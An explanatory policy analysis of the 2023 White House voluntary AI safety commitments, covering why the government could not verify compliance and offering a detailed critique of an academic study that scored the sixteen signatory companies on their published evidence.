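# Governments' inability to verify compliance with voluntary AI safety pledges

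## What did AI companies promise the White House in 2023?

In July 2023 President Joe Biden's administration obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI safety from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more companies made the same pledges over the following year. The pledges concern generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. They range from testing new models for dangerous abilities to supporting research on cancer and climate change. The administration wanted a quick measure while it pressed Congress for legislation, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023).

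Biden announced the first round of pledges on 21 July 2023 with leaders of the seven companies present. On 12 September the White House added Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, and called the pledges an "important bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024, when the White House described the pledges as "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". The first seven included most of the firms able to build the strongest models of the day, but some later signatories mainly sold software or services built around models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a promise to guard a model's inner workings is a poor fit for a company that largely does not develop models.

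Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Officials issued them as a short fact sheet and a longer text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprints the longer text in full. The fact sheet describes the commitments more generously in places, so what a reader can hold a company to depends on which version they use.

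### Disclosure and verification

Disclosure is what a company chooses to publish about its own conduct, while verification means checking the company's claims against evidence it does not control. A developer's blog post saying that outside experts tested its new model is disclosure. An outsider begins to verify that claim by getting the results directly from the experts and finding out which version of the model they had access to and for how long.

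In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define verification as confirming whether a specific claim or commitment is true. They argue that publication alone cannot do this. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep many security details confidential, and readers of a company's own account can rarely tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

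Some pledges are easier for outsiders to verify than others. A company that offers outside researchers rewards for reporting flaws has to advertise the offer, so anyone can look it up. It is harder to judge how well the company guards against theft by employees, because almost all the evidence is internal.

### The pledges on safety and security

Red-teaming, the subject of the first pledge, means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. A tester might try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to culture a pathogen. The testing is internal if the company's own staff do it and external if outsiders do. The signatories committed to both. They undertook to develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for all major public releases of new models within the pledges' scope, and to draw on independent experts in the relevant fields. They also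 promised to give "significant attention" to five subjects:

- whether a system makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to design, acquire or use;
- whether it helps people find or exploit weaknesses in software;
- what happens when it interacts with other systems and uses tools, including its capacity to control physical equipment;
- whether a model can make copies of itself;
- bias, discrimination and other risks to society.

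In the same pledge, the companies promised to study how AI systems reach their decisions and how to make those systems harder to misuse. They also promised to publish their red-teaming and safety procedures.

The pledge does not specify how much testing is enough. *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, observed that the companies would have red-teamed their models before release anyway, and that the pledge gives no detail of what the testing will look like or who will do it. The pledge also does not specify how testing should affect release. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, asked whether senior staff must see the red team's results before they decide to launch, and whether outside experts would get the model as it stood just before release or an earlier version that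 might still change in training. The companies did not answer these questions, which would determine whether a test could stop a dangerous release.

The White House loosened the wording for the second round. In the September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promise to give attention to the five subjects only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A company can leave out biology if it judges the subject irrelevant to its model, although testing is the usual way to find out whether it is relevant.

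The second pledge, on information sharing, opens with "Work toward". Its firmest commitment is to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared safety standards. One example in the text is the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Such a forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities, emerging threats and attempts to get round safeguards, but no company undertook to share any particular information with anyone. The companies would "engage closely" with governments, civil society and academia, but only "as appropriate".

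At least one signatory described this pledge in stronger terms. In *The precautionary principle* (2023), published on the day of the announcement, Inflection AI wrote that it "will share key findings" about risks and dangerous capabilities with companies and governments. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, spoke of finding weaknesses in models and then sharing the methods with rival developers, according to an Associated Press story that Macau Daily Times ran as *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards*. As the pledge was actually worded, a company could keep much of it by joining an industry forum. Five days after the July announcement, as Ee and O'Brien note, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Outsiders can easily confirm which companies are members, but it is hard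 to confirm what those companies tell one another. The September signatories also said they would share information only in ways consistent with privacy laws, regulations and "contractual obligations".

The third pledge covers model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In the Center for a New American Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Tim Fist, a fellow at the US think tank, describes them as simply a software file listing billions to trillions of numbers. Anyone who copies the file has the model. The signatories promised to treat the unreleased weights of models in scope as core intellectual property. They would give access only to people whose jobs require it, keep and use the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", and set up a "robust insider threat detection program" to catch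 theft or sabotage by their own staff.

A "robust" programme should match the protection the company gives its own most valuable trade secrets, so a firm that guards its secrets badly could guard its weights just as badly and still be consistent with the wording. Fist wanted the pledges paired with a way for companies to prove they had met them, and warned that in security, doing something "on paper" is very different from doing it well enough to reduce the risk.

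Deliberate release of weights is a separate problem. In the fact sheet, the companies agree that they should release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". The longer text lacks even that sentence. Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, called the line "a gaping hole", because people who download a model can strip out its safeguards. Meta had released Llama 2 the week before, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day.

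The fourth pledge covers bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Each company committed either to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses in systems within scope, or to include AI systems in a bounty programme it already had. The pledge counts "unsafe behaviors" as weaknesses, so it covers more than ordinary software bugs. It sets no minimum reward and provides no legal protection for researchers who report flaws. The companies also did not promise to fix the flaws outsiders find, though the fact sheet refers to flaws being "found and fixed quickly".

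The other four pledges fall under the heading of trust:

- The fifth is to develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-made audio and images, with tools to detect them; it does not extend to text.
- The sixth is to publish a report on each significant new model within scope, covering its capabilities, limitations, safety evaluations and appropriate uses.
- The seventh is to prioritise research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy, and to protect children.
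- The eighth is to support the use of advanced AI against problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats, and to support education about AI.

### Which models the pledges covered

In July 2023 the White House wrote that, where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of that frontier were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Five pledges, on red-teaming, model weights, bounties, watermarking and public reporting, refer to models or systems in scope, so they did not cover any model already on the market at the time. Fist noted that they also would not cover later models no more capable than GPT-4.

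On 22 November 2023, four months after signing the pledges, Inflection AI announced in *Inflection-2* (2023) that it had finished training a new model. It called Inflection-2 the "second most capable LLM in the world today" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind behind chatbots), and its benchmark tables put GPT-4 first. A second-ranked model is not more powerful than the industry frontier, so under the July wording Inflection could have released it without external red-teaming or a public report and broken neither pledge. The company did not claim any such exemption. It wrote on the same page that it had been the first to sign the pledges and that its safety team rigorously evaluated its models.

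The word "current" makes the July threshold somewhat unclear. It may refer to the frontier on the day of signing, which most leading developers would soon pass. Or it may refer to the frontier at the time of each release, in which case the commitments would only ever cover a model that beat every other model in the world. Inflection-2 is out of scope on both readings.

In September the White House changed the standard of comparison to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Inflection-2 would have been covered under that standard, since Inflection described it as substantially more capable than its predecessor. The new wording suited the second group of companies, few of which could expect to overtake GPT-4, but it also left a gap, because a company can release a smaller, cheaper model to millions of people and, if it is weaker than the company's best,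 the five pledges don't cover it. Neither text specifies whether the September clause replaced the July one for the first seven signatories. There is also no agreed test of "overall more powerful", so a company whose new model is better at programming and worse at mathematics has to judge for itself whether its promises apply.

### What the companies did not promise

Biden announced that the companies would implement the commitments immediately, but they set no deadlines, such as a date for having an insider threat programme running. They did not specify how much testing they would do, in hours, people or money, who would do it, or who would choose the "independent domain experts". They did not agree to report to any government body on their compliance, and the White House gave no agency the power to check it. The Associated Press reported in a story carried by Fortune on the day of the announcement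 that some of the commitments call for third-party oversight, but without detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The pledges also set no standard of evidence. Wang and colleagues, who later scored the companies on their public record, found no criteria for deciding whether a company's actions were sufficient and had to write their own. This is a problem for conscientious companies as well as their critics, because two firms could in good faith read "robust" or "appropriately secure" quite differently and both report that they had kept the pledge.

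Very little of the text requires companies to publish anything. The sixth pledge requires public reports, and the first includes a promise to disclose red-teaming and safety procedures in them. Companies may still withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities if they think publishing them would be irresponsible. In the Roosevelt Room, Biden described the companies' duty more broadly as testing their systems, assessing the risks and "making the results of these assessments public". The signatories did not promise to publish an account of what they had done on weight security, information sharing or bug bounties. A company that published nothing about its insider threat programme therefore broke no promise, and its silence is not evidence that it had no programme.

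The pledges have no end date. The companies "intend" them to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Nobody is assigned to decide when that has happened, and the text does not specify whose regulations count. The Trump administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which had built on the pledges, but Wang and colleagues point out that this did not undo the pledges.

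## Why could the US government not check?

To check a company's promise, a government needs a standard to measure it against, access to the evidence, people who can judge that evidence, and a consequence for a company that withholds it. The White House set up none of these for the 2023 pledges.

The administration was still working out how to check AI companies. In April 2023, three months before the announcement, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency within the Commerce Department, asked the public for advice and received more than 1,400 comments. Its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), published in March 2024, describes accountability as a chain in which disclosure and access make independent evaluation possible, and evaluation then supports consequences such as regulation or legal liability. By then the first pledges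 were eight months old, and the agency still thought that "much more work is needed" on standards for audits.

### The four requirements

Suppose a federal official had visited a signatory in late 2023 and learned that twelve people had spent two weeks trying to get a new model to help with biological weapons. The official could not have said whether the company had kept its red-teaming pledge, because nobody had defined how much testing counted as the "significant attention" it promised.

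The government's difficulty was partly scientific. In the text of the pledges, the White House called safety evaluation, including red-teaming, "an open area of scientific inquiry". Caleb Withers, a researcher at CNAS, wrote three days after the announcement that there was no straightforward way to identify the full extent of AI systems' dangerous capabilities. Better drafting could not have solved that problem, but the White House could have set many of the missing standards without new science, such as deadlines or a minimum number of days for outside testers. Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, called for target dates because, without them, companies racing to release products would have little reason to prioritise public transparency.

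The pledges also gave the government no audit right, meaning a legal or contractual right to inspect a company's records, systems and staff. Officials could inspect a company only if it invited them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that developers have strong incentives to limit what auditors see unless the law requires otherwise. An audit might leak trade secrets. It might also expose weak performance or poor risk management, damaging the company's reputation and possibly making it legally liable. They cite Google's lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, when the company claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code.

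The government was also short of people who could judge the evidence. On the day of the announcement, White House chief of staff Jeff Zients said in Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* that legislation was needed "to build the capacity to have the experts that we need". Reviewing a biological red-teaming exercise requires an understanding of both pathogens and language models, while reviewing the security of model weights requires specialists in computer security and insider threats. Goodman recommended that the government invest in staff able to design, conduct and review AI evaluations, and welcomed the creation of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024, seven months after the first pledges.

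Finally, a company that refused a request for evidence would have faced no penalty under the pledges. Refusal can have consequences other than a fine. In financial auditing, an auditor who cannot get the necessary records can qualify the published opinion or decline to give one, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company withholds access without good reason. But such measures only work if someone is responsible for requesting the evidence. The government did have some general powers. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary" (2023)* argued that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the pledges, and Biden's executive order of October 2023 required some developers to share test results.

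### What it would have taken to check each pledge

The table infers, from the wording of four of the pledges, what evidence would show that a company had kept its word.

| Pledge | What the company claims | Evidence that would settle it | Who held the evidence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Staff and independent experts tested each major new model in scope, with significant attention to the listed risks | Dated test plans and results, a record of which version each tester used, and the terms given to outside testers | The company; outside testers held their own part | Internal records and interviews with testers; use of the model to repeat some tests; public documents for the published procedures |
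| Information sharing | The company joined a forum for safety standards and worked toward sharing information about risks | Membership lists, and records of what the company knew, what it passed on, to whom and when | The forum published its membership; the company and the recipients held the rest | Public documents for membership; internal records and interviews for what members shared |
| Weight security | Only staff who needed the unreleased weights could reach them, in a secure environment with a robust insider threat programme | Access lists and logs, storage settings, security test results, incident records, and the same records for the company's other trade secrets | The company and any cloud provider that stored the weights | Internal records, site visits and interviews |
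| Bug bounties | The company rewards outsiders who report weaknesses in its AI systems, including unsafe behaviour | The programme's published terms; for how it works in practice, the reports received and rewards paid | The company published the terms; it and the people who reported flaws held the rest | Public documents for the terms; internal records for how the company handled reports |

The government had some evidence of its own on information sharing, because its agencies knew what companies had told them. They did not know what companies had found but not disclosed, so when a company reported nothing, the agencies could not tell whether it had found nothing alarming or had chosen to withhold what it found.

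To check weight security, an inspector would have to examine how the company guards its other trade secrets as well as its models, because the pledge defines adequate protection for the weights by comparison with those secrets. That is a lot of access to ask of a company that made the pledge voluntarily.

### What access to a model can reveal

Anyone can use a public chatbot, so it may seem that outsiders could test the safety claims for themselves. Casper and colleagues explain why this achieves less than one might hope. They distinguish several kinds of access:

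- With black-box access, an auditor can send a system inputs and study the outputs, but can see nothing of what happens in between.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
- White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and the values it computes as it works. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further.
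- Outside-the-box access covers the surrounding information: source code, training data, documentation, development methods and the findings of the company's own tests.

A member of the public who uses a chatbot has black-box access to the finished product. If they ask it how to culture a dangerous pathogen and it refuses, they can't tell from the refusal what caused it. A red team may have found that an earlier version would answer, and the company fixed the problem. The company may have trained the model to refuse anything that sounded dangerous and never tested it on biology. Or the model itself might be willing to answer, but a separate filter blocks the request. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access does not let an auditor study such filters separately from the rest of the system.

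Suppose instead that the chatbot answers. This reveals a weakness in the product, but the red team may have missed it, or may have reported it to managers who released the model anyway. Either case could be consistent with the pledge, which required testing but no particular response to the results.

Black-box tests are also better at finding failures than at ruling them out. An auditor can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but no finite number of harmless answers can prove that there are none, unless the auditor makes further assumptions about the system. Public testing can therefore disprove a company's claim that its model never does something, but it is much less useful for confirming that the company was careful.

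White-box access would help an auditor study the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it to look for harmful abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove. But even a complete copy of the weights contains no record of who tested the model, when, or what they reported. According to Casper and colleagues, an auditor needs outside-the-box access to examine a developer's methods. Dated test reports would be more useful than the model for checking the red-teaming pledge.

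Using a model reveals even less about how its developer stores the weights. A chatbot gives the same answers whether its weights sit on an isolated server or on one that hundreds of employees can copy from, and it keeps working as before if a thief copies them. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors that a company may protect its public product well, with user authentication and monitoring for abuse, while leaving its weight storage or training systems comparatively exposed. They report that at least two leading AI companies have had intellectual property related to AI research stolen.

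An inspector of weight storage would need access to the developer's systems and, in some cases, its premises. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for letting auditors study an AI system on the developer's site. The agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities, and the same arrangement would suit a check on physical and computer security. But its inspectors work under international agreements, and nobody had agreed to anything comparable for AI.

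*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and time to work, each of which a company can grant or withhold. Evaluators who get no access before release have to use the commercial product, where safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do and usage limits can leave them with too few results for reliable statistics. Evaluators who are invited to test early do not always get much time. Two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025.

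The access needed to check the 2023 pledges would have depended on how thorough the check was. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks testing several versions of a system and read a limited set of internal documents. They largely accept the company's statements and can miss a gap between its paperwork and its practice. The second level takes months and adds interviews across the company, records of decisions and samples of testing logs. Auditors can then repeat some of the company's evaluations and catch basic security failures. At the third level, they may examine any system or decision over several years. The fourth is meant to detect determined deception.

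To check red-teaming and weight security, the government would probably have needed something close to the second level. Even that level is reliable only if the company is not actively deceiving its auditors and the parts they sample are typical of the rest.

### What officials said about enforcement

Zients told Axios that the government needed legislation to gain "the regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable" and to make the companies' actions last. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, said that government would have to do "a lot more" and that he thought the companies recognised this. In the same interview, Zients said that companies should have to answer the question "How rigorous are your security protocols?", but the weight-security pledge gave him no way to find out.

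He sounded more confident on NPR, the US public radio network, where he said the administration would "enforce these commitments" with every lever available to it, and added that legislation was needed too (Michigan Public, *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*). NPR found no exact outline of how the White House could hold a company to account. Nor did it find a clear account of who the outside testers would be or how they would be chosen, apart from a plan to test some companies' systems the following month at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas. O'Brien and Miller (2023) noted in the Associated Press article *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that the pledges named no auditor.

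The word "enforce" therefore overstated what the government could do under the pledges. The government might have pressured a company that openly broke its word, but it first had to learn of the breach, and none of the levers Zients mentioned gave it a routine way to do so.

### Whether speed excused the lack of monitoring

In the White House's defence, it described the pledges as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that managing the risks would take new laws, oversight and enforcement. Zients told Axios that the government had learned from its slow response to social media that "we've got to move fast". The law firm DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) predicts that binding rules will take time and that the pledges will provide "some measure of accountability" until then.

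Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired a hearing on AI four days after the announcement, shared much of this view. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he thanked Biden for acting but called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable." He thought they had shown that security testing and transparency were achievable without stifling innovation. He next wanted testing and auditing by objective third parties or, preferably, by a new government body.

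Others disagreed about how much credit the pledges deserved as a first step. Paul Barrett of New York University told VentureBeat that they were an important first step, but that Congress had to legislate promptly because nobody could enforce them. James Steyer, head of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, told the Associated Press that many technology companies do not "walk the walk" after making voluntary pledges. Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, granted in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023) that it was easy to call the pledges too weak, too vague and too late, but defended them given how slowly AI legislation was progressing in the United States. Six days earlier, Tech Brew (2023) had reported that she did not expect much to come of them. Perhaps she valued them mainly for what they might lead to.

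Morar and Trivedi's objection is harder to answer because it does not depend on Congress. They argued that a voluntary agreement, lacking government enforcement, needs some other kind. Companies could have worked with civil society groups to set up interim reports, independent audits and agreed consequences for falling short. The lack of legislation explains why the White House could not compel anyone to open their records, but not why the pledges never asked the companies to report on their own progress. Wang and colleagues later suggested a public report, six months after signing, on what each company had done on each commitment. They also found that the White House's 2024 voluntary commitments on image-based sexual abuse followed some of their recommendations, so the same administration could evidently write tighter pledges without a new law.

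Companies might have refused to sign anything that involved inspections, and the White House may have preferred seven signatures on a loose text to two on a strict one. That is a plausible excuse for leaving out audits, but a weaker one for leaving out progress reports. Companies willing to stand beside the president and make eight promises seem unlikely to have refused to sign because they would have to report their progress.

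## How did outside researchers score the companies?

At least eight of the 16 signatories chose to publish some account of how they were keeping the pledges. Anthropic published a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken. Wang and colleagues praise the page as a model for other companies, but they dispute some companies' claims to have kept their pledges. In their study, they put the same questions to all 16 signatories, which they describe as the first comprehensive analysis of these pledges.

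### How the scoring worked

Jennifer Wang of Brown University, Kayla Huang of Harvard, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford split the text of the eight pledges into 30 indicators, yes-or-no questions each based on a verbatim excerpt. For example, the seventh pledge commits companies to "empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children". The researchers turned this into four questions, one for each phrase. They scored 16 companies on all 30 questions, for a total of 480 scores.

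The researchers gathered blog posts, technical reports, system cards and policies the companies published by 31 December 2024. They also asked Perplexity, an AI search service, what each company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit each indicator, and read the pages it found. They did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis, partly for fairness, since each company could then control its own score by deciding what to publish.

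For questions about a particular model, the researchers scored each company's flagship. They chose o1 for OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic and Llama 3.3 for Meta. They chose Phi-4 for Microsoft, which built that model itself but also offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service.

A company earned one point if its documents showed that it had done what the excerpt describes, and zero otherwise. The researchers set their own standard for each question. To earn the point for empowering a trust and safety team, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google passed because its team reviews products before launch. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, but the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team and gave the company zero.

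The researchers gave no credit for statements of intent. Apple said it intended to label AI-generated images in their metadata, the descriptive information stored inside a file, but it got no point because it gave no evidence that it had started.

### What the companies scored

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13.3%). Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The mean score was about 53%.

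| Company | Signed | Frontier Model Forum member | Points out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 23 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 22 | 73.3% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 66.7% |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 66.7% |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 16 | 53.3% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | 15 | 50.0% |
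| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 15 | 50.0% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 13 | 43.3% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | No | 11 or 14 | 36.7% or 46.7% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | 11 or 12 | 36.7% or 40.0% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 4 | 13.3% |

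Palantir and Scale AI have two totals because Wang and colleagues give different figures for them in different parts of the paper.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other companies, a gap of about ten points out of 30. Membership itself explains little of this gap, because the researchers counted it as evidence of information sharing, which was worth at most two points.

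Early signatories also scored higher. The July 2023 group averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices matched the pledges better.

Six of the seven July signatories belong to the Forum, so the effect of signing early is hard to separate from that of membership. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average. Its score does not suggest that signing early made much difference, though one company is weak evidence. Perhaps companies competing to build the strongest models publish long technical reports about them anyway, and earn points for them.

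Scores also varied widely from pledge to pledge.

| Pledge | Indicators | Points awarded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 34 of 64 | 53% |
| Weight security | 3 | 11 of 48 | 23% |
| Bug bounties | 2 | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| Watermarking | 4 | 59 of 64 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 72 of 112 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 35 of 64 | 55% |
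| AI for major problems, and education | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |

A company's total score depends partly on how many questions the researchers could draw from each pledge. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 points and bug bounties for two, though neither the White House nor the companies had said that reporting was more than three times as important.

Wang and colleagues also report averages that give each pledge equal weight. On that basis, OpenAI rises to 85%, Anthropic falls to 77%, and Microsoft, at 74%, overtakes Google, at 72%. The overall mean falls to 49%. Two different figures for the same company may therefore reflect different weighting rather than a change in the researchers' scores.

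### Points for products that companies did not make

Of the 59 points awarded for watermarking, 33 went to companies for products they did not make, which is partly why companies seem to have done far better on it than on anything else.

The pledge covers only audio and images, and eight companies had no flagship model that produced either: Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI. The researchers gave each of them all four points by default. Amazon also got one point by default because its Nova models did not produce audio. The eight companies to which the pledge applied did well, averaging about 84% even though Apple scored zero.

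Awarding points by default is reasonable when judging compliance, since a company that makes no images can't break a promise to watermark them, but it makes the totals less helpful for comparing companies. Four of Inflection's 11 points came from watermarking. If the researchers had left out the questions that did not apply to each company, Inflection's score would have dropped from 37% to 27% and Anthropic's from 80% to 77%. The share of available points earned by all the companies together would have dropped from 53.3% to 49.5%.

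### How reliable the scores are

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and question, each recording a source and a supporting quotation. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%. All four researchers then discussed the other 117 and settled on a score for each.

Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement", which is a little generous. On yes-or-no questions, people agree fairly often by luck. Suppose that each scorer had awarded points at random to 53% of the questions, roughly the share in the final results. They would have agreed about half the time (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50). The real scorers got about halfway from there to perfect agreement:

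(0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51

Statisticians call this measure Cohen's kappa, and a common rule of thumb describes 0.51 as moderate agreement.

The 117 disagreements average about seven per company. If they were equally likely to go in a company's favour or against it, two people scoring alone would typically finish two or three points apart on its total. The discussions should have made the final scores more reliable than that. But only three points separate OpenAI in first place from Microsoft in fourth, so the order at the top is uncertain. The ten-point gap between Forum members and the rest is much harder to explain by chance or one scorer's habits.

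Much of the disagreement came from the ambiguity of the pledges, so the researchers refined their criteria during scoring. That is a sensible way to deal with vague text, but it means they settled some of the rules after seeing what the companies had published. Their decisions on AI safety research at Adobe and Apple are hard to reconcile. Adobe got no point because the researchers did not count its work on bias and fairness, but Apple got one, for which they cite a paper on reducing toxic language in models. They gave Google a point for listing the intended uses of Gemini, but cite a model card for Gemma, a separate family of models. They also cite several web pages as accessed in May 2025, and the companies could have changed those pages since the December cut-off.

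Readers can find such problems because Wang and colleagues published a reason for every score and a source wherever they had one. The same tables explain why the paper's most quotable result, the average score for weight security, is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the body.

The two totals differ because of Palantir. In the detailed tables, the researchers gave it all three points for weight security by default because they did not consider it a frontier model developer. Including those points, the companies earned 11 of a possible 48, or 22.9%. But elsewhere in the paper, the researchers list Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero and say that no company got full marks. Those statements fit only the lower total, 8 of 48. Like Palantir, Scale AI was scored on a software system, Donovan, but the researchers did not give it the same exemption.

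These three points also explain why Palantir has two totals. Scale AI's second total comes from a point for sharing information with other companies that appears in the summary chart but not in the company's own table.

Slips like these may also explain some of the variation in the overall mean. Wang and colleagues posted their preprint on 11 August 2025 and revised it on 24 September. Their abstract presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives the mean as 52%. Their paper for an AI ethics conference gives it as 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the body. The company totals listed in that paper's text average 52.5%, and adding the extra points for Palantir and Scale AI raises the average to exactly 53.3%. These discrepancies don't change the top six places, and the two calculated means differ by less than one percentage point. Neither calculation produces the 54%.

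### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence. The company may have done nothing. It may have done what it promised but kept the details private, or published something too vague to earn the point. The researchers may also have missed the right document, since companies take pages down or put them in hard-to-find parts of their websites.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the pledges did not require companies to publish anything. They defend using public documents because the companies made their promises in public and had spoken in favour of transparency. They also think most companies could disclose more without harming their security, finances or reputation. That is a good argument for publishing more, but outsiders still cannot tell what a company has done if it publishes nothing.

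How much should silence count against a company? Take a made-up example with 100 companies, of which 70 have an insider threat programme. Suppose that one in ten of those 70 describes its programme publicly, and that no company claims to have a programme when it has none. Then:

- seven companies have a programme and describe it;
- 63 have a programme and say nothing;
- 30 have no programme and say nothing.

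Of the 93 companies that published nothing, 63 (68%) have a programme. Finding nothing published should therefore lower an observer's estimate of the chance that a company has a programme by only two percentage points, from 70% to 68%. But a scoring study would give a point to only seven companies and report a score of 7%, when the true rate was 70%.

The result depends mainly on how often companies disclose the programmes they have. If *p* is the share of companies with a programme and *d* is the share of those that describe it, the chance that a silent company has one is:

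p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If nine in ten companies with a programme described it, a company's silence would lower the estimated chance that it has one from 70% to 19%. A zero is therefore strong evidence that a company lacks a programme when the programme has to be advertised, as with a public bug bounty, and weak evidence when companies usually don't publicise it. The scoring counts both kinds of zero equally in the total.

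The study scored companies on what they disclosed about themselves and did not attempt to verify it. The researchers asked for more than a bare promise, but they had no way to inspect what a document described. Two companies with identical practices could get different scores because one had written a longer blog post, and a company could raise its score by publishing more without changing anything else.

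The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct undermined the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave Meta the point anyway, to keep a consistent baseline for all companies.

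### Where silence breaks the promise

The reporting pledge is different because it is a promise to publish. A company that released a model covered by the pledge and published nothing about the model's limitations broke the pledge, even if its staff had studied those limitations thoroughly. The seven reporting indicators are therefore the best part of the study for judging compliance.

All 16 companies described what their models could do, and 15 listed uses they considered inappropriate. Twelve listed appropriate uses, and 12 described limitations. Companies disclosed much less about safety. Seven reported on risks to society, five met the researchers' standard for safety evaluations, and five published results from adversarial testing, or red-teaming. Even OpenAI, which ranked first overall, did not earn the points for limitations and appropriate uses. Wang and colleagues observe that companies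 have an obvious market incentive to report capabilities. Companies gain less from publishing their models' failures.

Some of these zeros are debatable. Of the 11 companies that got no point for safety evaluations, five had published some: Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. The researchers marked down four of them because their published tests did not cover severe risks such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apple's entry describes its published evaluations but gives no reason for the zero. But companies pledged to report the evaluations they "conducted". A company that never tested its model for biological risks but published every test it ran might have fallen short on red-teaming while keeping this part of the reporting pledge. If those five companies had got the point, the total would have risen from five to ten.

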